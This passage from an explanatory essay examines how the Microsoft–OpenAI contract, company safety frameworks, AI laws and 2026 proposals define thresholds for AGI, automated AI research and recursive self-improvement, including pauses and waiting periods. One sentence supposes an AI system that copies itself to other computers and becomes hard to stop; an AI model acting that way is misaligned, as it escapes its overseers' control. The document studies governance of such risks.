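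This made some sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed. But it made little sense as a definition of AGI, since a chatbot funded by advertising might earn $100 billion without matching an expert at anything. The test also reportedly depended on the systems' potential earnings, so someone would have had to forecast sales before deciding whether AGI existed.

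In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Willison, 2026). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do this before a declaration, its models would be subject to computing-power thresholds, which were far above what the leading models of the time had needed.

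The panel dealt with a conflict of interest. If the payments came to $5 billion a year and a verdict of AGI ended them three years early, the verdict would save OpenAI $15 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount, so neither company would be a credible judge. But a panel can only be as consistent as the definition it applies, and the companies' announcements did not include one. In February 2026 they said only that the contractual definition was unchanged.

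Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI removed the main reason for needing it. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis of the deal, adds that the percentage stays the same, the payments are now capped, and the AGI condition has gone. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. These terms don't settle whether a verdict that AGI has been reached could still end Microsoft's separate right to research methods before 2030.

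When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right. The two companies had tried using a board's judgement, a profit figure and an expert panel to decide when AGI had been reached, but eventually tied the payments to a date instead.

### Company thresholds for automated AI research

Safety policies can't use a date, because their purpose is to respond to what AI can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all have thresholds for AI R&D automation. These thresholds are close to the progress definition but cover only AI research. Each policy has one test for whether AI can do the research and another for whether progress has sped up.

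| Company | Automation test | Acceleration test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to about five times the cost | AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" exists | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
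| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |

A company can cross its threshold by passing either test. The tests correspond to two of the claims people often combine under the progress definition: that research is automated and that it is fast. A company could therefore cross its threshold while people still choose every research direction, if progress had sped up enough.

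An AI meets Anthropic's automation threshold only if it doesn't need scientists to tell it what to try next, but it can cost more than the people it replaces. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, an AI that could replace all of them for $5 billion would meet the threshold. The threshold officially also covers other fields in which fast progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because AI is probably strongest there and the field is easier to assess.

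The acceleration test has been harder to write. In February 2026 it referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one. This could mean either that AI itself improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive, and in April Anthropic (2026) specified the first meaning. Because extra research effort has diminishing returns, a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be well short of doubling the speed of AI progress.

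A July revision addressed the case where AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose AI capabilities have been rising by 10 points a year on some index. Research gets harder, and the rate would have dropped to 4 points without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic would still say that the threshold had not been crossed, because such a trend might well continue at the same rate, and the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". That is a fair reading of what acceleration means, but it allows a company to become very dependent on AI to do its research without crossing this threshold, and the automation test would be met only when AI could replace everyone.

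Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The first version of the policy promised a pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a rival that lacks strong safety measures, though the company says it might pause anyway.

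Anthropic's other plans for models of this kind include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and a published report on the risks with at least one outside review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies are creating anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. So the people who decide whether the threshold matters also run the company that a delay would hurt. This is the main reason outside assessments such as METR's are valuable, even when experts still disagree about whether the company has crossed the line, as they do about Anthropic's acceleration.

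OpenAI's policy has a higher threshold and stricter consequences. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, OpenAI requires stronger security. At the "Critical" level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

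A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the acceleration test responds too late. At five times the old pace, seven months of research would produce about three years' worth of progress, all before anyone could confirm that the speed-up had lasted "several months". Under a twofold test, the same seven months would produce 14 months' worth. The objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's other test, since a superhuman research agent would meet it on the day it appeared. But OpenAI gives no measure of "superhuman" there, so in practice the red line may depend mostly on the slower acceleration test.

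The post also criticises the lack of any evaluation of GPT-5.5's self-improvement from outside OpenAI, although outsiders evaluated the other categories of risk. It proposes a halt when an independent body finds that an AI's 50 per cent time horizon, as measured by METR, has passed two months. That threshold would be easier to verify than a "generation" of models if there were tasks long enough to test it. Two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours, about twenty times the longest horizon that METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

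OpenAI has already applied its "Critical" rating in another category, cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, reports that Astra reached that level because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards. It had paused its largest planned training run in August while it improved its controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A "halt" under this policy can therefore be quite short, because it ends when OpenAI has met a standard it wrote itself. The company was also preparing a new version of the framework, so its self-improvement thresholds may change before any model reaches them.

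### Separating AI's contribution from staff and chips

An acceleration test must rule out ordinary causes, because a company can speed up by buying far more chips without automating anything. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in one year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times, which could come about in several ways.

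| Year | Growth in computing power | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| Many more chips | 27 times | 3 times | 81 times |
| Much better research | 3 times | 27 times | 81 times |
| Some of each | 9 times | 9 times | 81 times |

In the second row, research has gone no faster than usual, so the doubling is not evidence of automation. In the third row, algorithms have made three ordinary years' progress in one, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. The growth equation with λ = 0.7 implies that this takes about 4.8 times the usual research effort. If the company has also doubled its effort by hiring people and running more experiments, AI would account for the remaining factor of 2.4.

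Even with perfect records, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between AI and other causes. Suppose a company doubles its staff and AI makes each person twice as productive, so research effort quadruples. Removing either the AI or the new staff would cut that effort in half. Each therefore seems responsible for half of the total, yet neither could have produced the fourfold increase alone. AI can also affect the other causes, for example by earning the money that pays for chips and salaries.

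The most convincing approach would be a randomised trial that keeps chips and staff constant and changes only the AI. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others last year's, with equal budgets for experiments, and compare what the teams achieve over several months. This would measure the effect on particular projects, but it would underestimate AI's contribution because good ideas spread between teams, so the teams with the older model would benefit from the newer one too.

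Under Anthropic's policy, the doubling only has to be *plausibly* due in large part to automation, and the trend has to seem likely to bring further acceleration. The policy sensibly doesn't require proof of the cause. The standard for the doubling itself is stricter. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. If progress used to average 10 points a year but reached 13 in the best such stretch, the new pace must reach 26. This guards against mistaking a recovery from a slow period for an acceleration.

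OpenAI's test measures how long a new generation takes and does not separately account for growth in chips or staff. It also depends on what counts as a generation. The policy gives the improvement from o1 to o3 as an example, but a company that released smaller improvements more often could not compare them with that jump unless it also fixed a scale for measuring improvement.

### Laws that count computing power and revenue

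Legislators have mostly avoided these problems by leaving AGI out of their laws. The European Union's AI Act has special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses similar thresholds.

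A developer above these thresholds has to assess and manage severe risks and report serious incidents, whether or not anyone would call its model AGI. Developers can do most of the counting of computing power themselves, which is much easier than judging whether a machine matches an expert. A company knows how much computing power it plans to use before training begins, so the law can apply before anyone has seen what the model can do. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk group.

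These thresholds become less effective over time because the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company can reproduce a model that took 10²⁶ calculations with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later, which is below California's threshold. After a little over two years, it would fall below the European one too. The most capable models keep getting bigger and will stay covered, but a small company's copy of a once-dangerous model may not be. The thresholds also don't distinguish between kinds of ability, so the office system and the research system imagined earlier would have the same legal status if their training runs were equally large.

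Company policies can acquire legal force indirectly. GovAI notes that frameworks such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York rules, and California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company's own threshold for automated research could therefore, in principle, become legally binding. But Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and uses separate documents to address legal duties that go beyond it. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that the law doesn't require. Companies can change a threshold much more easily if it appears only in the voluntary document.

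The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is named after a level of intelligence. The commitments the Associated Press reported concern company management: internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. A company could meet them all without deciding whether its AI is superintelligent. The accord is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

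### Proposals to limit intelligence or speed

By late 2026 politicians and companies were proposing stronger rules that depend on what AI can do. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar describing the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control", but the article itself refers to systems that can exceed human capabilities. These two definitions cover different systems. A chess program exceeds human capabilities and is easy to control, while a system that is mediocre at most things might be very hard to stop once it has copied itself to other computers. A ban based on exceeding human capabilities would also have to state how many tasks an AI must do better than people, because AI's abilities vary widely between tasks.

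OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each of a series of thresholds. To set these, OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words (or parts of words) that actually come next, then

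perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were picking at random from ten words. A better model might have a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is attractive as a shared standard because anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate it.

Perplexity is an odd way to compare AI with people, however, because no particular perplexity corresponds to matching an accountant or a chemist. It also measures only the model, whereas Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed only what the software around the model retained. A company could therefore build a far more capable system without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI's "other evaluations" would have to detect this, and they would bring back the arguments about which tasks to include. OpenAI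 also wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model, which is closer to Casar's concern than to either definition of AGI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, testing, evaluators embedded in companies and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the mandatory tests, so the company would no longer make the decision alone.

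The waiting period works even if nobody can tell whether AI has crossed the progress threshold. Suppose each model could design and train its successor in ten days. Without a wait, a company could produce about 36 generations a year. A 60-day wait would reduce this to about five, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four. Even if AI became much faster at research, the 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait, which would still allow 15 generations a year in this example.

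This limits how often a new model can contribute to the next one, but not how much each generation improves. The previous model could also continue its research during the wait, perhaps with better software around it. Somebody must still decide which models are powerful enough to require a wait, so the proposal needs a capability threshold. That threshold can be lower and rougher than a definition of AGI, because setting it slightly too low would delay a company's model by some months, rather than block it permanently as a ban would.

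OpenAI takes a similar position on the most extreme case, fully autonomous self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports its view that this "is not happening today" and that companies should not pursue it until they can do so safely. OpenAI also says the decision should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. Critics of Amodei's plan told Common Dreams that it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

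### Whether governments would have time to act

Nesov distinguishes AI that can do most jobs from AI that can do research. He argues that if the first arrives well before the second, governments may have time to restrict the hardware that AI runs on, but they won't if both arrive together. In most arguments about what to call AGI, the order of the two thresholds has no such practical importance.

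Job losses would be visible to everyone, while automated research would happen inside a few companies. Voters who had lost work to AI might therefore support limits on chips that seem extreme today. How much time governments would need depends on how they act. The EU took more than three years to turn its first draft of the AI Act into law, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about a year and a half before it was due to take effect. But the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips applied within weeks. One year would be too short for most new legislation but long enough for a government that already had the legal powers it needed.

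Restricting hardware might not be enough either, because AI labour may be able to make up for how few experiments companies can run on the chips they already own. The restriction is more likely to work if it comes early, before better algorithms make those chips more useful.

Nesov's hopeful case also assumes that AI will cause widespread unemployment before it automates AI research. Forecasters such as the AI Futures Project expect AI to automate AI research before it matches experts at everything else. If they are right, a government that waited for widespread unemployment as a warning would miss the period when limits on hardware could still slow automated research.

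Waiting only for the progress threshold would be just as risky. The office system would not meet Anthropic's or OpenAI's tests for automated research, however many jobs it replaced, and neither would many models that criminals could misuse. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks in the same month that the company said fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening. A law that took effect only at the progress threshold would not yet have applied to Astra, even though its maker considered it a new kind of danger. Relying on human-level performance alone would also be a mistake, because the research system would escape attention.

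A government therefore needs at least two triggers, neither of which has to mention AGI. Unemployment insurance and retraining should respond to what AI does in ordinary jobs, and limits on chips or self-improvement should respond to what it does in AI research. The second trigger is harder to administer because the evidence belongs to the companies, so the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would have to be in place before the government needed their measurements. Legislators could also authorize hardware restrictions in advance and specify what evidence would justify imposing them, which would make even a short gap between the two thresholds useful.
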